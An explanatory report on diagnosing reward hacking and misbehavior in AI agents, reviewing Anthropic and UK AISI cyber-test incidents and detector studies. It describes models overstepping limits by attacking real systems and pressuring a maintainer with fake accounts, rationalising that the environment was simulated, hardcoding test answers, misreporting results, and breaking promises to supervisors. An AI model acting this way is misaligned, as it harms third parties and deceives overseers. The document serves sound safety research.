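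It doesn't show that Mythos 5 was indifferent to reality. The plain statement always stopped the model from publishing by the original route, though in 22 percent of samples the model looked for a simulated way to publish. "Might be real" also covers many degrees of confidence, so the model may sincerely have thought a simulation more likely. That would not excuse it, because an agent that sees a 10 percent chance that it is breaking into a stranger's systems should stop and check. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real.

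Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote openly that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. Evidence that access was forbidden made a difference, but more evidence that the business was real did not. The percentages fit 48 samples per condition, so the drop from 69 to 23 percent would be from 33 samples to 11, which is too large to put down to chance.

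Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of samples when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. The method may exaggerate the effect, because each sample starts from a transcript full of questionable actions, which the model may just continue. Anthropic also used language models to simulate some tool outputs and judge the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

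The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as a hopeful sign about newer models, turned out to be mostly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of samples. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50 percent chance, but if the chances were strongly correlated, it might never stop.

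When Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit after accidentally cutting off its own target, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run.

### Signals from inside the models

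Anthropic's least certain evidence comes from the models' internal activity, which it examined with two tools. The first, natural language autoencoders, turns that activity into a paragraph of text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, this text indicated that something was real. The second tool measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. It found signs of words like "probably" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2 percent in comparison text.

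Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it didn't write down. The first tool can produce false descriptions. It also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Neither tool can establish that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

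### The same model with the internet switched on deliberately

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, helps separate the model's behavior from the effects of misconfiguration, because UK AISI's tests allowed internet access by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

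In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run with edits to the compaction summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

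Anthropic's plain statement worked better than the 16 edits. The statement was in the latest tool output, while the edits were in a summary of earlier work, so the momentum effect may explain the difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All 15 kinds pointed toward a simulation, and the team saw none for the opposite conclusion. Careless reasoning would presumably produce mistakes in both directions, so this supports the charge of bias.

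Six of the seven models in that comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

It is harder to say how much newer models have improved. In Anthropic's own simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which in this case was true. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their tests, did better partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. They recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when a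 model says it is in a simulation.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A language model flagged mild forms of it, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0 percent late in training. The rate didn't rise over training in the other models either.

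Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training doesn't directly reward biased reasoning. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because a reward could sustain a habit that would otherwise have faded. A more direct check would compare the rewards of rollouts with and without biased reasoning on the same task, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

One pattern in Mythos 5's training looks more like the incidents. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the website or application was only simulated. These episodes clustered in computer-use tasks where flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. The sites were in fact simulated, so the model would not have learned from those tasks to tell a simulation from the real thing. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one.

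The closest thing to a controlled experiment tested the effect of training on deliberately impossible tasks, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. The copy's average score on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. This is good evidence that such tasks help, but weaker evidence of how much the original omission mattered, because the original tasks were fewer and the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions.

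### Did the models game the task?

The prompts instructed Claude to find the flag but did not specify which systems were in scope. Taken literally, they permitted a search anywhere, so the incidents look at first like specification gaming. In July, Anthropic thought that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

Behavior counts as specification gaming only if it scores well, and entering an unrelated company's database brought Mythos 5 no closer to the flag. Its run timed out while it was preparing another package. Anthropic thinks publishing a package inside the exercise may have been the intended solution. If so, the plan was legitimate, and the harm came from carrying it out on the real internet.

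The missing scope is still a flaw in the written design. In the reminder experiment, a clear rule stopped Mythos 5 most of the time when it had just been stated, so the omission mattered. But the same rule failed in most samples three turns later, so adding it to the prompt at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions might not have been enough.

### Two faults at once

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, but it doesn't mean isolation was the only thing that failed.

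| | Model stops at signs of a real system | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Test is isolated | No outside harm | No outside harm, and the model's fault stays hidden |
| Test is open to the internet | Little or no harm | What happened in 2026 |

Repairing either fault would have prevented most of the harm, so showing that one repair would have worked does not show whether the other fault exists. The July report correctly identified a misconfiguration, but it wrongly treated that finding and the models' own statements as a substitute for testing the models. The resampling experiments did test them, and the UK AISI incident involved similar behavior without an accidental connection.

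UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the two problems separately, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. An outside commentary, noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, puts more of the blame on the developer and calls each condition that the incidents shared a design decision. This is fair for the missing scope and the choice to run the models without their usual security safeguards, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had decided to leave internet access open.

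METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is conducting its own investigation. Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Redactions can limit what such work makes public. In a separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript from the incidents, so outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of that run, but they can't repeat the resampling without access to the model.

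## Tests that separate the causes

In July, Anthropic stopped its diagnosis at the first fault that could explain the incidents. Investigators are less likely to make that mistake if they work through a fixed list of tests and write down beforehand what results each possible cause would produce. The possible causes are a misspecified objective, a bug in the reward code, an environment fault and a faulty update rule. The tests below are in rough order of effort, from those that need only saved files and a few scripts to those that need new training runs.

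### Saving the evidence

The team should first save the exact code, settings, library versions, model weights and raw rollouts, including any rollouts that training discarded. It also needs weights from before the behavior began, because several later tests restart training from them. If another company's model graded the rollouts, the team should save the grader's replies too, since the company may change or withdraw that model.

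The team should also test the saved reward code by running the saved rollouts through it. This should reproduce the rewards in the training log, whichever of the four causes is responsible. If it doesn't, the team has saved the wrong version, or the reward depends on something nobody recorded, such as a random seed. A match shows only that the copy is accurate, because a bug in the reward code would produce the same wrong rewards again.

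### Scores that can't be right

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system in which language models write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outsiders reran one with a reported speedup of about 150 times and found that it was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

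A rough calculation can expose claims like this without rerunning anything. Suppose a kernel has to read 1 gigabyte and write 1 gigabyte on a GPU that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second. It needs at least 2/3,000 of a second, or about 0.67 milliseconds. If the standard version takes 1 millisecond, no correct replacement can be more than 1.5 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would mean the kernel is skipping the work or the timer is wrong.

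An impossible score points to the reward code or the environment. A misspecified objective usually yields a possible score because the agent does what the design rewards, and a faulty update rule doesn't change how the code scores a rollout. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got "impossibly high scores" by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task setup.

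A possible score is little evidence against a bug, because most bugs produce ordinary-looking numbers. An apparently impossible score can also be valid, because a limit holds only for the work the investigator assumes is necessary. For example, if a task's correct output is always zero, a kernel can write the zeros without reading its input.

### Agents that can't learn

A scripted agent follows fixed instructions, so the update rule can't affect its score. The most useful script is often one that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The benchmark checks a database at the end of each conversation. Some customers ask for changes that the airline's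 rules forbid, and in those cases the database should remain unchanged.

An agent that scores 40 percent on those tasks is therefore only two points above an agent that never acts. It may still have solved more than 2 percent of the tasks, because it may have passed different ones from the inactive agent.

The do-nothing score alone doesn't identify the cause. In τ-bench, the scoring code seems to have compared databases as its designers intended, so the fault was probably in the design. But a coding bug, such as a grading program that returns "pass" by default when it crashes, could produce the same 38 percent. To tell these apart, the team can work out by hand what score the written design should give an agent that does nothing. If the code gives a different score, the problem is in the code or the environment. If the scores match but are too high, the problem is in the design.

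For the comparison in the cleaning-robot example, the team should script random actions as well as the intended and strange behaviors. The main danger is that a badly written walking routine may score below a sliding one even when the objective favors walking.

### Recomputing the reward from the design

In independent recomputation, someone who has not seen the reward code writes a new scoring program from the written design and runs it on the saved rollouts. The investigator compares the new and original scores rollout by rollout, because averages can agree when individual scores don't. The new program should start from the raw record of each rollout. If it reuses totals from the original code, any errors in those totals will carry over.

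For the cleaning robot whose programmer forgot the subtraction, the program that follows the design gives the loop 0 points and the running code gives it 50. That disagreement points to a bug in the reward code. Under the other three causes, the two programs should agree, because a misspecified objective produces the same bad score in both, a leaking bin distorts both scores equally, and a faulty update rule takes effect only after scoring.

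Agreement between the two scoring programs is weaker evidence, because two programmers can make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. If a language model writes both scoring programs, they may share even more mistakes. Disagreement can also mislead, because the new program may contain the bug, or the design may be flawed, vague enough to allow both readings.

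Recomputation also can't correct bad data. A second program that used the wrong answer key for Claude's triangle problem would also have rewarded 48. A learned reward model has no formula to recompute, so the team has to compare its scores with people's judgments.

### Training again under changed conditions

The remaining tests usually require training or at least running the agent somewhere new.

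In a tiny environment, a person can work out the best behavior by hand. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then waits for the rollout to end. The red button gives 1 point now and subtracts 2 points at the last step, while the blue button gives 0 points. Blue is better because red's total is −1. An update rule that skips the last step will train the agent to press red, because it counts only the 1 point. The reward and the environment are both simple enough to check by eye, so a wrong choice points to the update rule.

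Slightly larger worlds still have exact answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) includes a small grid world with code for value iteration, which computes the best policy when the rules are known, and for methods that learn from experience. If a learner settles on a different value for some square than value iteration does, it either needs more training or has a fault. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns a well-known set of grid worlds into text for language-model agents to play.

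An update rule can pass a test in a tiny environment and still be flawed. GRPO's length bias, for example, appears only when answers differ in length, so a task where every answer has one token would never reveal it.

Moving the policy to a second simulator tests for an environment fault. If the robot can slide along the ground only because of an error in one physics program, sliding should stop working in another. If the cause is a misspecified objective or a bug in the reward code, sliding should still earn reward there. But trained policies often do worse in any unfamiliar simulator, so the investigator needs a control, such as a scripted walker. If the slider's speed falls by 95 percent and the walker's by 10 percent, the first simulator probably has a fault that helps sliding. If both fall by 95 percent, the test shows very little. Two simulators can also share an error, especially if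 they share code. For a language-model agent, the equivalent test is to rebuild the environment separately and try the same commands there.

Changing one component at a time comes closest to a decisive test. The team restarts training from weights saved before the behavior began, each time replacing only one of the reward code, the environment, the objective or the update rule.

Even this test can identify the wrong component as the cause. The NetHack agent's hallucination trick depended on both the task reward and the language model's preferences, so removing either would have stopped it. But the error was in the check for the Oracle, and neither change would have fixed it. A replacement should therefore correct a specific suspected fault and leave everything else unchanged. If either of two faults can produce the behavior on its own, correcting one may change nothing, so the team also has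 to test correcting both together.

Training also involves chance, so each version needs to be run with several random seeds. Suppose the behavior appears in four of five runs with the original code and none of five with the correction. If the correction made no difference, a split this favorable to it would occur about 2 percent of the time. With three of five against none, the figure is about 8 percent. Five runs are far too few to test a correction for a rarer behavior, such as the judge exploit that appeared in only one of Su's runs. Repetition shows how reliable a result is, but any of the four causes can produce a behavior in every run or in only a few.

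| Test | Misspecified objective | Bug in reward code | Environment fault | Faulty update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay saved rollouts | Same rewards | Same rewards | Same rewards | Same rewards |
| Compare with physical limits | Score usually possible | Score may be impossible | Score may be impossible | Score usually possible |
| Script the strange and intended behaviors | Strange one usually scores higher | Strange one usually scores higher | Strange one usually scores higher | Intended one scores higher |
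| Recompute reward from the design | Scores agree | Scores differ | Scores usually agree | Scores agree |
| Train in a tiny environment with a hand-checked reward | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer | Often a wrong answer |
| Move to a second simulator | Behavior still pays | Behavior still pays | Behavior stops paying | Behavior still doesn't pay |
| Correct one component and retrain | New objective stops it | Corrected code stops it | Repaired environment stops it | Corrected rule stops it |
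| Repeat over random seeds | No distinctive result | No distinctive result | No distinctive result | No distinctive result |

Several tests from the cases fit into this order where they apply. Reference matching and reformatting help when a judge supplies the reward. Altering inputs that the reward should ignore reveals whether it depends on them. Paired comparison on the same task can find which of many rewards favors a habit. Resampling instead tests what the model responds to, so it helps when the environment and the model may both be at fault.

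### Combining the results

Few of these results are conclusive, so it helps to treat each as evidence that makes a cause more or less likely. In a hypothetical example, a team has ruled out the update rule. Based on its past projects, it estimates a 60 percent chance of a reward-code bug, 30 percent of a misspecified objective and 10 percent of an environment fault. It then recomputes the rewards independently and gets the same scores.

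The team estimates how likely that agreement was under each cause. If there is a bug, the scores agree only when the second programmer makes the same mistake or the saved rollouts never trigger it, so the team assigns 0.1. If the objective is misspecified, the scores should nearly always agree, so it assigns 0.95. It assigns 0.9 to an environment fault because the fault might corrupt the records and make the two programs read them differently. The team then multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and divides each product by their sum, 0.435, to get the new probabilities.

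| Cause | Before the test | Chance of agreement | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in reward code | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 | 14% |
| Misspecified objective | 30% | 0.95 | 0.285 | 66% |
| Environment fault | 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 21% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) After a single test, wrong code has gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely, but its probability is still about one in seven. A team that rewrites the objective now, without another test, has about a one in three chance of working on the wrong thing.

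The answer depends heavily on how independent the recomputation was. If the second programmer had looked at the original code, the chance of agreement despite a bug might be 0.5. The probability of a bug would then be about 44 percent, compared with 42 percent for a misspecified objective.

### What automatic detectors measure

Teams that train large models can't examine every rollout by hand, so they use programs that flag likely gaming. An investigator can start with the flagged rollouts, but the flags mostly don't show why the gaming was possible.

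Shihab and colleagues built six such detectors for games, simulated robots and other small environments. One looks for a high training reward with poor performance on the true objective, another for unusual patterns in the reward, and another for scores far outside the normal range. On 2,156 rollouts labeled by three experts, 78.4 percent of the combined system's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7 percent of the hacking cases (its recall). A later version of the work describes the method as an "evaluator stress test", which varies features that shouldn't matter and checks whether the score changes.

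That precision depends on how common hacking was. Experts found it in 21.3 percent of the rollouts, and the published figures imply that the system flagged about 6 percent of the rest. If hacking occurred in only 1 percent of rollouts and the error rates stayed the same, just 12 percent of alarms would be correct. The main detector also needs a measurement of the true objective, which real projects often lack.

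The detectors work from symptoms, although their names refer to causes such as reward tampering and exploits of environment bugs. A sudden jump in reward could come from a coding error, a leak in the simulator, or an agent that has just learned to earn a correctly specified reward.

The most detailed comparison for coding agents is *EvilGenie*, by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026). They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They compared three detection methods: held-out tests that the agent never sees, language-model judges that read the final solution, and a check for edits to the test files. People then reviewed the flagged cases. The table covers three older products, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but its judge figures exclude Gemini CLI.

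| Check | False alarms | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 honest mistakes among 14 flagged solutions | Shortcuts that happened to pass every test, and attempts to cheat that failed the visible tests |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3 among 296 solutions without hacking | 2 of 12 cases of hacking |
| Edits to test files | All 6 flagged Gemini runs had correct solutions | Answers written directly into the solution |

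The judge did best, with no known misses and one false alarm on the 145 problems whose tests were sound. That result probably overstates its accuracy a little, because nobody reviewed most of the solutions that every method had passed, and short programming problems are easier to judge than large projects. As Gabor and colleagues note, METR also found that GPT-5 missed 16.7 percent of hacking on METR's more complex tasks, but with a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

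Detecting gaming doesn't explain why it happened, as the other nine problems show most clearly. Their tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. Codex hardcoded answers to specific tests on four of the nine and Claude Code did so on three, compared with 0.7 percent and 2.1 percent of the sound problems, respectively. A detector would be right to flag these solutions as gaming, but the fix is to correct the tests. Both cases the GPT-5 judge missed involved an incorrect test, which the judge had no access to because it received only the problem and the solution.

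Investigators can also mistake a correct flag for a bug in the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in environments with planted chances to cheat. After skimming the runs that the grader had flagged, peralice thought the grader had a bug because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported numbers in its own code. In one of those environments, adding a line that identified it as part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent. A team that repairs a reward and mentions testing in the prompt at the same time could therefore credit the repair with a drop in cheating that the prompt caused.

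### Does the model aim at its grader?

A model may exploit a reward out of habit, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that. Its behavior often looks the same in either case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that changes what the model believes about its grader and measures whether its behavior shifts to match. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

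Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a crude example in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Other models treated similar setups as traps and did what the user asked.

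The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, papers and company memos, that describe the preference as a fact. Teaching only this belief would leave the result ambiguous, because a model that learns graders like a certain coding style and starts using that style may have assumed that users like it too. So the documents also say that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.

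The researchers train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader G prefers a feature *f* and the other party D prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with the feature, the result is

gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*)

The gap is about 0 for a model that ignores both preferences, 1 for a model that always sides with the grader, and −1 for a model that always sides with the other party.

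One test used two saved copies of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
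| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late copy mostly followed the grader, even when that meant breaking its word. The 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of its gap comes from becoming more honest once it believed that honesty earned reward.

To check the method on models with known habits, the team trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The test also gave sensible results for a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice,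 that model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

A small gap is harder to interpret, because training on the documents may not have worked. The researchers had to adjust their training method many times before it worked reliably. The extra training could also change the model in unintended ways. The trend over time comes from a single training run.

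A large gap is a warning that the model will probably exploit any error it finds in its reward, but it doesn't show whether the error came from a programmer or from the design. A small gap doesn't rule out gaming, since a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any representation of a grader.

### How common each cause is

The team in the worked example could estimate its starting probabilities from past projects, but published research offers much less to go on. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) examined 761 posts and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub, sorted the faults into a taxonomy and had 19 developers and researchers check it. The study is useful evidence that programming faults were common and varied in an earlier generation of systems. We can't use it to estimate the share of strange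 behavior that bugs cause, because people post about faults they have noticed and suspect are in the code, and someone with a misspecified objective might not think there was anything to report.

The labels from Shihab and colleagues suggest the opposite balance. About 90 percent of the hacking that experts identified fell into three categories close to a misspecified objective. The remaining 10 percent or so fell into the other three categories, which include exploits of bugs in reward code and environments. But many of the environments were standard benchmarks that other researchers had debugged for years, and some of the rest were built to provoke hacking. A new project with untested code will probably have a larger share of bugs.

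Recent surveys of language models count cheating regardless of what made it possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Rogero (2026) reviews several other measurements in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In one, Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software tasks, and the auditing model judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. That figure does suggest a cause, because Claude could only retrieve solutions that the test environment left within reach. Rogero also finds that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

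The newest figures, from December 2026, vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was using. The same percentage can therefore include runs affected by a flaw in the scoring code and runs affected by a badly worded task.

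The lowest rates also rest on very few cheating runs. Gray Swan repeats each test five times. If that means 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8 percent is a single run. A model with a true cheating rate of 3 percent would score 0.8 percent or lower in about one set of tests in nine.
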